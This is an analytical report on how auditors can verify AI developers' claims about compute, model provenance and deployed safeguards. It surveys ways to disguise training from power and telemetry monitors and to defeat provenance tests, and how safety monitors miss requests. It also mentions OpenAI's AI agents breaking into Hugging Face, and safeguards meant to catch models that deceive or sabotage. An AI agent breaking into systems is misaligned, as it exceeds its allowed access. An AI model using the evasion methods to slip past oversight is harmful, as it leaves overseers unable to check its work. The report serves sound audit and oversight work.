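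A commitment shows that a file existed by a certain date, but not that the file was new. To rule out an old run, the auditor could give the developer a random number on the first day of training and require the developer to use it to shuffle the training data. An old run would have used the data in a different order and would fail the replay. Together, the random number and the commitment give the earliest and latest dates when the work could have happened. This method is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, where the model generates data as it trains and nobody can set the full order in advance.

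Commitments can also reveal a shared base model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) publishes hashes of the starting and final weights for each run, along with a commitment to the dataset. If two models have the same starting hash, the auditor knows to count the base model's compute only once in a total.

That system also provides a zero-knowledge proof, which can show that a calculation was correct without revealing the private data behind it. With such proofs, the auditor would not need access to the model, but they still take a great deal of computation. Cankaya cites a system that needed 803 seconds on an A100 chip to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. At half its peak speed, the chip could run the same pass without the proof in about a third of a second.

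### Measuring power and network traffic

Training and inference (running a finished model) draw power in different patterns. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) recorded the power drawn by one Nvidia H200 chip in 930 five-second samples, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not been trained on. Gargiulo also recorded 680 samples of training disguised as inference, using four methods. According to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), the classifier still worked against many of these disguises, but not all.

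In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) trained software only on recordings of the current drawn during permitted work, which was idling and inference, and the software flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, even with five kinds of disguise. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

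One false alarm is too few to estimate the rate precisely, but at that rate a large data centre with a sensor on each of 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The auditor could sensibly investigate only when many sensors go off together, since a large training run uses thousands of chips. Kimpson also found that incomplete or corrupt recordings of declared work can undermine the method, so the auditor has to supervise the recordings used to train the software to recognise normal activity.

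The chip's own activity counters are cheaper to read than external sensors, but an operator can falsify them. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) trained a classifier on more than 1,400 records of such readings, and 59 of the 93 training workloads were disguised. For counters read once a second, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* cites an accuracy of 98.2%, which fell to between 43% and 87% against the hardest disguised workloads. More detailed counters can greatly slow the work. One method that identified inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy had an overhead of 1,200–5,300%, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours.

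A power meter for the whole building would be much easier to install than a sensor on every chip. In large training runs, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, which makes the building's power use rise and fall in a regular pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* concludes that a meter outside the operator's control could detect this pattern and that hiding it would be expensive. But this result comes from a model of a data centre, not measurements at a real one, and it applies only to training in which the chips work in step.

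Network taps are further from routine use. Baker and colleagues estimate that a tap between servers could collect 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the tap would have to record samples or process the data immediately. They consider it an unsolved problem to prove from such data that a cluster ran only the declared program. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a simpler tap that hashes all traffic entering and leaving the data centre. This tap would not directly prevent secret training, but it would make the results harder to get out.

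These measurements can show that chips did either more or less training than the developer claimed. They can't show whether a training run was for safety or for product development, because both may produce the same sensor readings. The auditor would still need the project records to determine that.

Converting measurements into FLOP is also imprecise. Suppose sensors show that H100 chips were active for 10 million GPU-hours, and the developer declares 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 50% utilisation, that work would take about 6.7 million GPU-hours, leaving 3.3 million unexplained. At 40%, it would take about 8.4 million, leaving 1.6 million. A modest error in the assumed utilisation can therefore double the apparent amount of hidden work.

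### Cankaya's case against relying on totals

Cankaya argues that checking only totals, such as a model's training FLOP or the split between training and inference, can't prevent secret AI development when states don't trust each other. A state could use 10²⁵ FLOP to train an approved model or a forbidden one, and the total would be the same. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies every piece of work, down to a single pass through a model.

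In the proposed system, network taps hash the data that enters and leaves groups of AI servers. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the developer keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the developer must supply the matching data to a sealed group of computers inside its own facility. Computers trusted by different parties repeat the work, and a short verdict leaves the facility only if their results match.

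The argument is also convincing for double counting, because duplicated hours can fit within a plausible total. If each piece of work has its own hash and timestamp, a developer would find it much harder to present one run as two. But an auditor checking a milestone claim doesn't need to identify every pass through a model. Commitments to the checkpoints of each large run would provide most of the benefit with far less equipment.

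The full system may be too expensive for this purpose. Cankaya's target is for it to cost less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. For a $10 billion cluster, those limits are $1 billion and $100 million. That might be acceptable for a treaty on dangerous AI, but it is far too much for finding a duplicate in an annual report. Training is also the hardest activity to monitor, because the taps would have to surround the whole cluster or capture the enormous flow of data between its chips.

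The recurring checks could be much cheaper because the number needed doesn't grow with the size of the data centre. If 300 random checks find no problem, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the work was falsely reported. With 3,000 checks, the limit falls to 0.1%.

Confidentiality is a harder problem, because the sealed computers would process model weights and customers' data, and some of them would belong to the verifier. Cankaya acknowledges that even a few leaked bits could matter, and that a malicious device could leak one bit at a time by deliberately causing errors. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues regard this conflict between transparency and security as the central political challenge for some AI agreements. They judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five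 years of serious effort.

Parts of Cankaya's system already exist, including the optical splitters that copy network traffic, but the full system is an early design that Cankaya published to invite criticism. Totals are too weak a check for rival states, but this system isn't ready to replace them.

### When ordinary records are enough

For most audits of a single company, ordinary records should be enough if an independent cloud company holds the billing data and the developer faces real penalties for lying. They are also enough when the claim is far from any relevant limit. For example, EngGPT2 was so far below the EU's systemic-risk threshold that fitting sensors to its chips would have wasted money.

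Direct verification is worthwhile when the developer controls all the important records, or when an unexplained difference is large enough to determine whether the developer crossed a threshold or met a commitment. The auditor could begin with interviews and a chip count, then replay parts of the disputed run. Permanent sensors and network taps make sense mainly where the developer might hide entire training runs.

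Replay is only possible if the developer kept the checkpoints, and a commitment made after the run is much weaker evidence of when the work took place. A regulator that might want to replay a run should therefore issue the random number and require regular commitments from the first day of training. Calculating the hashes takes very little compute, and the regulator can decide later whether a replay is necessary.

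## Detecting older models presented as new

Hashes identify an old model only if its file is unchanged, and checkpoint commitments help only if the developer made them during training. An auditor may have only a finished model and a claim that it is new. For such cases, researchers have developed provenance tests, which use statistics to check whether one model derives from another.

Suppose a developer says that it trained a model from scratch with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but it actually downloaded weights that another company had trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and added 2 × 10²⁴ of its own. Three quarters of the compute it claims was the other company's. A developer could also meet two milestones with one base model by releasing it in the first year and a lightly retrained copy in the second. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a startup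 that fine-tunes a downloaded model and claims to have pre-trained its own, to get around the licence. Fine-tuning takes orders of magnitude less compute than pre-training, so the temptation is strong.

### Comparing weights

Training starts from random weights, and traces of them remain in the trained model. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) use these traces in *Independence Tests for Language Models* to test the null hypothesis that two models started from independent random weights.

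Each layer of a language model contains thousands of "hidden units", and their order is arbitrary. In two independent models, unit 17 of one has no reason to resemble unit 17 of the other. In a fine-tuned copy, it usually does. The test works as follows:

1. For each layer, the auditor takes the weights that feed into every hidden unit in both models.
2. A program pairs the units of one model with those of the other so that the paired weights are as similar as possible.
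3. A rank correlation measures how closely the pairing follows the original order.
4. The auditor combines the layers into one p-value, which is the probability of such a close match if the models were independent.

The auditor chooses the false-positive rate in advance. With a threshold of 0.001, the test wrongly flags one in 1,000 independent pairs on average. Zhu and colleagues tried it on the 210 pairs formed by 21 models with the same architecture, and it identified all 69 related pairs. For fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 2, the p-values were below 10⁻³⁰⁷, while four unrelated models gave values between 0.16 and 0.60. This gap is wide enough for an auditor to use a much stricter threshold, which is needed when comparing many pairs of models.

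Further training barely weakens the result. One of the models the test identified as derived from Llama 2 was Llemma, which had since trained on another 750 billion tokens, equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's own training. Zhu and colleagues also trained two models on the same data with the same method but different random starting weights, and the test correctly classified them as independent.

The null hypothesis is about starting weights, not compute. The test could therefore flag two full training runs that began from the same random numbers, even though neither inherited any training. Before accusing a developer, an auditor should ask how it generated the starting weights. The test also can't tell whether model A came from B, B from A, or both from a third model, but the first-use dates in the claims register can help.

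A developer could defeat this version of the test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, which doesn't change the model's answers. Thakur and Khoury (*Training Leaves Traces*, 2026) avoid this problem by multiplying the weights entering and leaving each layer, so that the order of the units cancels out. They then remove the structure that all trained models of this type share and compare the rest. A score based on the shared structure alone did worse than chance at identifying related models. With that structure removed, the method perfectly separated related from unrelated models in two benchmarks, but even the larger models had only about 30 million parameters.

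The method also needs independently trained models of the same architecture to set its threshold. With *n* of them, the lowest false-positive rate it can guarantee is 1 ÷ (*n* + 1). With seven models, that rate is 12.5%. Guaranteeing 1% would take 99 models, and most architectures probably don't have that many.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that identifies a model's parent from a sample of 100–300 megabytes, without downloading all 15 gigabytes. It matched all 13 derived models to their parents and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons with other models. The benchmark is small, so even if all 107 comparisons were independent, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 2.8%. The tool can also estimate the proportions in a merged model, and came within 0.011 of the published values for one merge. An auditor could use these estimates to find out whose compute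 went into a merged model.

*Who Built This Model?* (2026) warns that existing methods fail to distinguish models in many situations. The paper promotes a rival method, but its warning is reasonable because most of these benchmarks are small.

### Comparing internal activations

Zhu and colleagues present a second test of the same null hypothesis that uses activations, the intermediate results of a model's calculations. This test also works on models with different architectures.

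In many language models, two sets of weights feed the same hidden units. The auditor runs the same text through two such models and pairs up their hidden units twice, once with the activations from each set. The two pairings should agree if one model derives from the other, even if someone has shuffled the units, and should be unrelated if the models are independent.

This test doesn't guarantee a false-positive rate, but its scores on 141 unrelated pairs were distributed much like proper p-values. It detected every related pair, and still identified a Llama 2 derivative after the researchers retrained any one of 32 layer components from scratch. However, one of four comparisons between the two models trained with the same method gave a score of 0.027, so an auditor using the common 5% threshold would have made a false accusation.

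The test can also show which parts of a model a developer reused. Zhu and colleagues identified which layers of a larger Llama 3.1 model Meta had used to build a smaller Llama 3.2 model. This detail would help an auditor when a developer admits to reusing one component but not the rest.

Later methods target models that have changed more. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) argues that extensive further training and removing whole parts of a model can substantially alter its weights, so it compares the models' internal computations instead. *AttnDiff* (2026) gives both models the same pairs of prompts and compares how their attention shifts. The auditor still needs access to the model's internals to use either method.

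### Comparing outputs alone

If the developer refuses that access, the auditor can still prompt the model. Nikolić and colleagues give a suspect model and its supposed parent the same random prompts and measure how often the two choose the same next token. Since unrelated models sometimes agree too, they also measure how often the suspect agrees with each of a set of control models. The test reports a relationship only if the suspect agrees with its supposed parent significantly more often than with every control, at an overall significance level of 5%.

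With 3,000 prompts, the test found 80–90% of derived models, and 90–95% of the relationships it reported were correct. The benchmarks contained more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. With enough prompts, however, even a coincidental similarity becomes statistically significant. On the smaller models, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised the detection rate from 56% to 77% but lowered the share of reported relationships that were correct from 95% to 92%.

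The choice of controls matters even more. With only four random controls on the more varied benchmark, fewer than 10% of the reported relationships were correct. Two medical models may agree just because both are medical, so an auditor testing one needs other medical models as controls.

The share of flags that are correct also depends on how many developers make false claims. Suppose 5 of 100 from-scratch claims are false, and the test catches 85% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones. It would flag about four false claims and five true ones. The test is more reliable for checking a specific allegation. When Nikolić and colleagues named the suspected parent model in advance, almost all the relationships the test reported were correct.

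Heavy further training can hide a new model's relationship to an older one because it changes the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues tried a different measure of output similarity and found that CodeLlama, which Meta derived from Llama 2, was less similar to Llama 2 than two unrelated models were. Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that the developer wasn't trying to evade the test.

Other tests compensate with better information about the older model. *Stemma* (2026) uses the older model's next-token scores but needs only text from the suspect model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order in which the older model saw its training data and gives exact p-values, but it is costly to run. A developer suspected of reusing its own model would have a record of that order.

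Distillation can cause weight tests and output tests to give conflicting results. A student model trained from new random weights is independent of its teacher under the weight tests, but its answers may be so similar that an output test flags it. An auditor who gets these results should ask about distillation before alleging that the developer copied weights, particularly since the EU's compute rules treat distillation and copying differently.

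### The Upstage dispute

Similarities between models are easy to find and misread, as a dispute in South Korea showed in January 2026. The government was running a competition to build Korean foundation models and was funding GPUs for the selected teams. The models had to be trained from scratch. One competitor, Upstage, had just presented a model called Solar Open 100B.

On 1 January, Ko Seok-hyun, head of the startup Psionic AI, alleged that Upstage had derived one of its models from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko's evidence was a 96.8% similarity between some of the two models' LayerNorm parameters, which rescale the numbers passing through a network. Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, replied that these parameters would be similar in any two such models.

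Kim's explanation is plausible. LayerNorm parameters usually start at 1, and cosine similarity is high whenever two lists of numbers share a large average. If two unrelated lists each had an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.18, their similarity would be about:

1 ÷ (1 + 0.18²) ≈ 0.97

Subtracting the average first would bring the similarity close to zero. These numbers are invented, not Solar's, but they show why 96.8% means little without a comparison with unrelated models.

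Shared architecture is also weak evidence, because developers publish their designs and others copy them. Many of the unrelated models in Zhu and colleagues' study had the same architecture. A developer can also reuse another model's tokeniser (the component that splits text into tokens) or training code without copying any weights. Any of these similarities is a good reason to run a provenance test, but can't replace one.

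On 2 January, Upstage presented training logs, checkpoints and experimental data in a public session broadcast live, KoreaTechDesk reported. Ko apologised the next day for publishing the allegation before checking it further. In a later post described by The Asia Business Daily, he said that nearly identical structure and training code would naturally make another set of the models' weights look similar. He still claimed that Upstage had used most of GLM's training code without saying so at the start. Upstage told Digital Today that it had used parts of an open-source codebase for its *inference* code, as the licence allowed, and had corrected the licence notice.

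The Ministry of Science and ICT accepted that Upstage had trained its own weights. It said in a 15 January briefing, translated in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project*, that experts considered Upstage's missing references, and those of another team, SK Telecom, an ethical shortcoming and not a technical reason to fail them. The training records are better evidence than the LayerNorm figure, but they came from Upstage. A calibrated comparison of both models' weights would have been a useful independent check.

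### Naver's disclosed encoders

At the same briefing, the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud, whose technical report disclosed that its video and audio encoders used another model's weights. Encoders convert video or sound into a form that a language model can process. The ministry decided that Naver had broken the requirement for teams to train their own models because it kept these weights frozen, meaning that it didn't train them further. The ministry had no objection to external encoders as such.

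Naver replied that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed one was only a small part of the model. The ministry said this explanation came too late to affect the result. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026) reported that Naver would neither object nor apply again. The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project* described the violation as fine-tuning foreign models, but the briefing transcript described a narrower problem, the use of frozen encoders.

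The ministry admitted it needed more specific rules and promised to score teams by how much of the training they had done themselves. Upstage passed the second round in August, according to Lee's *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026), and the government expects to choose two finalists in February 2027.

### The unresolved Pangu dispute

In July 2025, an anonymous group alleged that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied it. Bin Adil and Aamir report that the main evidence was a correlation of 0.927 between the two models in how the spread of their attention weights changed from layer to layer. Unrelated models typically scored 0.3–0.7 and derived models above 0.9.

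The comparison with unrelated models makes this stronger evidence than the LayerNorm figure, but it isn't proof, because a typical range doesn't show how often an unrelated pair would reach 0.927. The group's analysis later went offline, and no neutral party was able to repeat it. An auditor could have settled the matter by testing the weights and examining Huawei's training records.

### When derivation breaks a claim

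Whether one model derives from another is a question of fact, which tests and records can answer. Whether the derivation makes a claim false depends on the rule and on what the developer disclosed. Suppose an auditor establishes that a developer fine-tuned its 2026 model from its 2025 base. The same finding has different consequences for different claims:

| Claim about the 2026 model | Is it compatible with the finding? |
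|---|---|
| "We trained it from scratch" | No |
| "It is our second independently trained model" | No |
| "It is an improved version of our 2025 model" | Yes |
| "We used 2 million GPU-hours on it in 2026" | Yes, if that covers only the further training |
| "It meets our pledge to release a new model" | Only if the pledge allowed models built on an old base |

Disclosing reuse doesn't excuse a developer from a rule against it. Naver was eliminated even though it had disclosed its reused encoders. Upstage passed despite missing references because the ministry found no borrowed weights. If the rule allows reuse, the finding depends on whether the developer disclosed it. For pledges like the last one in the table, the regulator should define "new" before training starts. The definition should state which components may come from older models and how much further training they need.

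## Verifying that safeguards are deployed, new and separate

A pledge to deploy new safeguards needs to define "new" as much as a pledge to release a new model does. It also needs to define "deploy", because a developer can truthfully say it has a safeguard even if that safeguard is still being piloted or protects only one of its products. An auditor could check most of this with configuration files and logs, but this use of them is still mostly a proposal.

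### What counts as one safeguard

A sensible unit to count is one named safeguard, at one version, on a named model and product, for a stated share of traffic, from a stated date. An invented example would be:

*BioScreen, version 3.2, on Model A in the chat app, for 100% of requests, from 4 May 2026.*

Each line like this describes one deployment and gets its own row in the claims register. To count safeguards, the auditor merges any names that turn out to refer to the same software, then counts the names that remain. If the developer adds BioScreen to its coding tool in June, it has two deployments of one safeguard. If it retrains BioScreen in July, the version changes to 3.3, but the number of deployments and the number of safeguards stay the same.

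Reporting both numbers gives a company credit for extending a good classifier to an unprotected product without suggesting that it built a second one.

A first-use date shows whether a safeguard existed before a pledge, but not whether it adds protection. To find that out, the auditor can send the same test requests through the old and new sets of safeguards. If the old set stops 850 of 1,000 harmful requests and the new set stops 853, the new software adds almost no protection. The regulator should decide in advance whether the pledge requires new software or added protection.

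The definition of a safeguard also affects the count. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* covers "misuse safeguards", which are technical measures that developers use to stop people from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. BioScreen would qualify, but staff training and monitoring for a model misbehaving by itself while employees use it would not. A developer that counted those would report more safeguards than one that used the institute's definition.

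### Designed, installed, operating and effective

A developer that says it "has" a safeguard could mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

| State | Meaning | Evidence | What the evidence can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed | The developer has decided what the safeguard should do | Dated design documents | Whether anyone built it |
| Installed | The safeguard is part of the live product's configuration | A snapshot of the configuration, with the safeguard's hash | Whether requests reach it |
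| Operating | It checks live requests and acts on the results | Logs of requests, decisions and actions | Whether the decisions were right |
| Effective | It stops enough of what it should stop | The auditor's own authorised test | Problems that the test did not cover |

A configuration snapshot describes a single moment, and an engineer could change the settings an hour later. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and they recommend automatic monitoring of configuration changes. They also want findings to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. A developer could log the safeguard's hash with every decision, so that the auditor can see when the version changed or the decisions stopped.

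Developers often test a classifier in "shadow mode", where it logs what it would have blocked but lets everything through. The auditor should therefore count the requests in the logs that the safeguard actually blocked, rerouted or sent to a reviewer. For an access limit, the equivalent evidence is a list of approved accounts and refused applications.

Safeguards that protect a developer's customers may also be missing elsewhere in the company. In its August 2026 report on how its AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, OpenAI acknowledged that research workloads often lacked the safeguards it used in its products.

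To test whether a safeguard works, the auditor needs the developer's written permission and a confidential set of test requests. The requests should go through ordinary customer accounts to the live product, since a test server may have different settings. If the safeguard stops 178 of 200 harmful requests, its measured rate is 89%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 84–93%. A claimed rate of 95% for requests of that kind would then be hard for the developer to defend. The set should also include harmless requests, because a safeguard that blocked everything would stop 100% of the harmful ones.

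The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five principles that form a step-by-step plan. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases can also contain double counting. If two parts of the argument rely on the same test, the auditor should count that test as one piece of evidence.

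### When a safeguard operates but misses things

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) shows how easily a reader could mistake a safeguard that is operating for one that is effective. GPT-5.3-Codex is a coding model released in February 2026, and the first that OpenAI treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. A fast classifier picks out content about cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning monitor then judges how dangerous that content is.

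OpenAI gives the reasoning monitor a "system reliability" of more than 99.9%, which seems to mean that it almost always ran when it should have. OpenAI also tested the monitor on deliberately difficult examples, including some that an earlier version had missed. It caught only 77.8% of the user prompts and 88.8% of the model's responses that it should have caught. The monitor probably does better in ordinary use, but an auditor who recorded 99.9% as its effectiveness would greatly overstate it.

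The monitor also raised many false alarms. Only 24.1% of the responses it flagged in that test belonged in the dangerous categories. OpenAI acknowledges that false alarms add to its reviewers' work and can delay them in detecting real attackers, so an auditor should check how long flagged cases wait before a person reads them.

Test results also apply to particular versions. Expert testers spent 3,526 hours testing the monitor, but on earlier models, starting with GPT-5.2-thinking and ending with GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI changed the monitor's configuration a few times during the tests and later updated the policy that defines what the monitor should block. OpenAI thought the newer model could change some results, though probably not by much. That may be right, but the register should link those hours to the versions the testers used and mark the result for GPT-5.3-Codex as carried over.

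OpenAI also let the AI Security Institute test the safeguards, giving it a model with the monitor switched on. In about ten hours, the institute found a general weakness that let prohibited requests through. Logs can't provide this kind of evidence, since a log of the same requests would have shown the monitor running normally.

### Measuring coverage

Coverage is the share of relevant traffic that a safeguard checks. The figure for total relevant traffic has to come from a separate source, such as the billing system or the log of the servers that run the model. The safeguard's own log lists only the requests that reached it, so using that log for the total would always give 100%.

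Suppose a developer has three products, including an API that other companies' software uses to reach the model directly:

| Product | Requests a day | Share checked | Requests checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | 70 million | 100% | 70 million |
| Coding tool | 20 million | 50% | 10 million |
| API | 10 million | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 100 million | 80% | 80 million |

The developer can truthfully report 80% coverage. But suppose that 20% of harmful requests come through the chat app, 30% through the coding tool and 50% through the API. If harmful requests to the coding tool are as likely to be checked as other requests to it, the safeguard checks 20% + 15% + 0% = 35% of all harmful requests. If it stops 90% of those, it stops 31.5% of the total. A reader who multiplied 80% coverage by 90% effectiveness would expect 72%.

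The auditor can estimate where harmful requests come from by running the classifier on a random sample of stored requests from every product, including products the classifier doesn't normally cover. It will miss some harmful requests, so people should also read part of the sample.

A developer should also give separate coverage figures for safeguards that check a response before the user sees it and those that check the log afterwards. The second kind can report harm but can't prevent it.

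### What OpenAI and Anthropic said, and what outsiders could confirm

In February 2026, OpenAI wrote that it monitored "all internal Codex usage using standard scaffolds" (a scaffold is the software through which a model uses tools). IT Brief UK reported in March that less than 0.1% of traffic remained outside this monitoring, mainly in custom or local setups. The two statements are compatible because the first covers only standard setups, but summarising the first as "OpenAI monitors all internal use" would overstate the coverage. If the 0.1% refers to sessions and staff ran 5 million in a month, up to 5,000 would have gone unmonitored. Staff may also try their most unusual experiments in custom setups.

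OpenAI also acknowledged that the monitoring took place after the event, so it could not prevent harm in the way OpenAI's own standard for internal deployment would require.

Both coverage figures come from OpenAI. The AI Security Institute tested the separate monitor for customers' requests, and its test could show whether that monitor worked but not how much live traffic it covered. Outsiders usually get access before release, when tests can't measure coverage because the product has no public traffic yet. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Dave Kasten of Palisade Research said that outside evaluators often have just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release.

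Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes safeguard coverage by configuration. Mythos 5, the configuration for trusted partners, lacks Fable 5's extra safeguards. Anyone with access to Fable 5 can check whether it refuses certain requests. To calculate the share of traffic that the extra safeguards cover, an auditor would need the list of partner accounts and the number of requests to each configuration. If partners sent 3% of all requests, the extra safeguards could cover at most 97%.

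Anthropic has arranged for evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture to work inside the company. NPR reports that they will have access similar to an employee's. That might be enough for them to check such records, if their assignment includes it. Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic, so its independence needs separate scrutiny.

### How the count becomes inflated

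A developer can report too many safeguards without inventing any. The register or the logs should reveal each of these common cases:

| Reported claim | What happened | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Three new safeguards, against biological, chemical and cyber risks | The developer listed one classifier under each risk | Three register entries with the same hash |
| A new filter for 2026 | The developer renamed an older filter | The earliest log entry with that hash, searched across all years |
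| Four safeguards in four products | All four products send their requests to one service | The same service address in all four configuration files |
| A safeguard deployed across the coding tool | The developer ran a pilot on 5% of users | Requests checked divided by all requests, for each day |

Some of these claims are based on real work. If the developer retrained its biology classifier to recognise cyberattacks as well, the register should show a new version with a wider purpose, but still only one safeguard.

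Comparing hashes won't reveal a renamed filter if the developer has changed it even slightly. The auditor can instead run both filters on the same requests and compare their decisions. The overall rate of agreement will be high even for unrelated filters, because most requests are harmless and any reasonable filter will let them through. If each filter flags 1% of requests, the two will agree on at least 98% of them even if they never flag the same request. The auditor should look at the requests that at least one filter flagged, and especially at the mistakes, because two filters that make the same unusual mistakes probably have a common origin.

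A developer can reuse a safeguard's design without reusing its software. OpenAI says it modeled the two-stage cybersecurity monitoring of GPT-5.3-Codex on its earlier biology controls. If OpenAI built a separate system for cybersecurity, it can fairly count both. But GPT-5.3-Codex has the same biology safeguards as other GPT-5 models, according to its system card, so a regulator should not count those as new.

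A pilot can also look like full deployment if the developer reports only year-end coverage. A safeguard that covered 5% of requests for eleven months and 100% in December covered about 13% of requests over the year, assuming equal traffic each month. The start date and share of traffic in the register would make this clear.

A company with two overlapping policies can also count a safeguard twice, such as a classifier that satisfies a requirement in both. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article by Gallagher from the watchdog group the Midas Project, describes two policies at Anthropic, one detailed but voluntary and the other legally binding but, in Gallagher's view, vague. OpenAI also has an older framework for severe risks and a newer one for legal compliance.

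### Layers that share a component

Developers often arrange safeguards in layers so that one can catch what another misses. If two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests, and their misses are unrelated, the share that gets past both is:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%

This calculation is too optimistic if the layers share a component. For instance, two classifiers may have learned from the same examples, and a kind of request missing from those examples could get past both.

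Suppose that 20% of each layer's misses have a shared cause. Then 2% of all harmful requests get past both layers for that reason alone. Each layer misses another 8% for reasons of its own, and the two sets of misses sometimes coincide. The total is:

0.2 × 0.1 + 0.08² = 0.0264, or about 2.6%

Out of 10,000 harmful requests, 264 would get through instead of 100. Adding a third layer with the same weakness helps surprisingly little:

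| Share of misses with a common cause | Missed by two layers | Missed by three layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

With a 20% common cause, adding similar layers cannot reduce the total below 2%. Fixing the shared component would help more than adding another layer.

This simple model assumes that every layer has the same miss rate, that the shared cause always defeats all of them, and that their other misses are unrelated. Leaving out the small overlap between the shared and separate causes changes the two-layer result by only about 0.01 percentage points. The model also assumes that the mix of harmful requests stays the same, but people who discover what gets through will probably send more of it, so the true figure could be higher.

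An auditor can measure the overlap between two layers by running the same authorised test on each separately. If each layer misses 100 of 1,000 requests and they fail independently, both should miss about 10 of the same requests. If both miss 26, the layers are not failing independently. They may share a component, or some requests may be hard for any classifier to recognise. Either way the protection is weaker than it appears, but only a shared component is a reason to question whether the developer has two separate safeguards.

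The GPT-5.3-Codex card describes several links of this kind. The reasoning monitor sees only what the first classifier passes to it, so it can't catch anything that the classifier missed. OpenAI set the classifier to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content. If it caught exactly 90%, and the monitor caught 88.8% of the dangerous responses it received, together they would catch:

0.9 × 0.888 ≈ 0.80, or 80%

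Together, the two stages would miss 20%. Treating them as independent layers and multiplying their miss rates of 10% and 11.2% would give a combined miss rate of only about 1%. OpenAI measured the two rates on different kinds of content, so the 20% is only an illustration, but treating the stages as independent would be wrong whatever the rates.

OpenAI lists four safeguards for the model: safety training, the two-stage monitor, action against suspicious accounts, and access limits based on trust. The monitor's flags trigger account reviews, and OpenAI apparently also needs them to decide which users must verify their identity. The same list of dangerous behaviours guided safety training and the monitor. The safeguards can still be useful, and OpenAI has other sources of information, such as threat intelligence and a reward programme for people who report flaws, but a regulator shouldn't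 assume that the four would fail independently.

The auditor can list every pair of safeguards that share a component if the register of safeguards has a column for components, such as the underlying model, the written policy and the service that supplies the data. The developer could also switch off one component in a test copy of the system while the auditor watches which safeguards stop working.

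### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project alleged that the company had broken California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that under this law, companies design and disclose their own practices, and government bodies have powers to verify their claims.

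OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with High cybersecurity risk, to catch a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that, according to the Midas Project, OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before deployment.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode disagreed that the wording was ambiguous. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so this remains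 a public allegation without a legal finding.

The dispute is mainly about what OpenAI had promised. OpenAI said it was monitoring its staff's use of the model, but not in a way that would meet its standard for internal deployment. In the register, that monitoring would count as operating but would not count as effective at preventing harm. An auditor would then have to decide whether the framework required anything more.

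OpenAI's explanation has two weaknesses. First, OpenAI concedes in the card that the existing wording could give the impression that High cybersecurity capability was enough to require the safeguards. Second, if a company can clarify a rule while releasing the model it covers, it can narrow its promise whenever it needs to. An auditor should therefore apply the text in force before the release and record the clarification separately.

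OpenAI also had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It had treated the model as High risk for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that level of risk, but it did not apply the same caution to autonomy, where the evidence was also uncertain. Neither point proves that OpenAI broke the law, which is for California's authorities and courts to decide.

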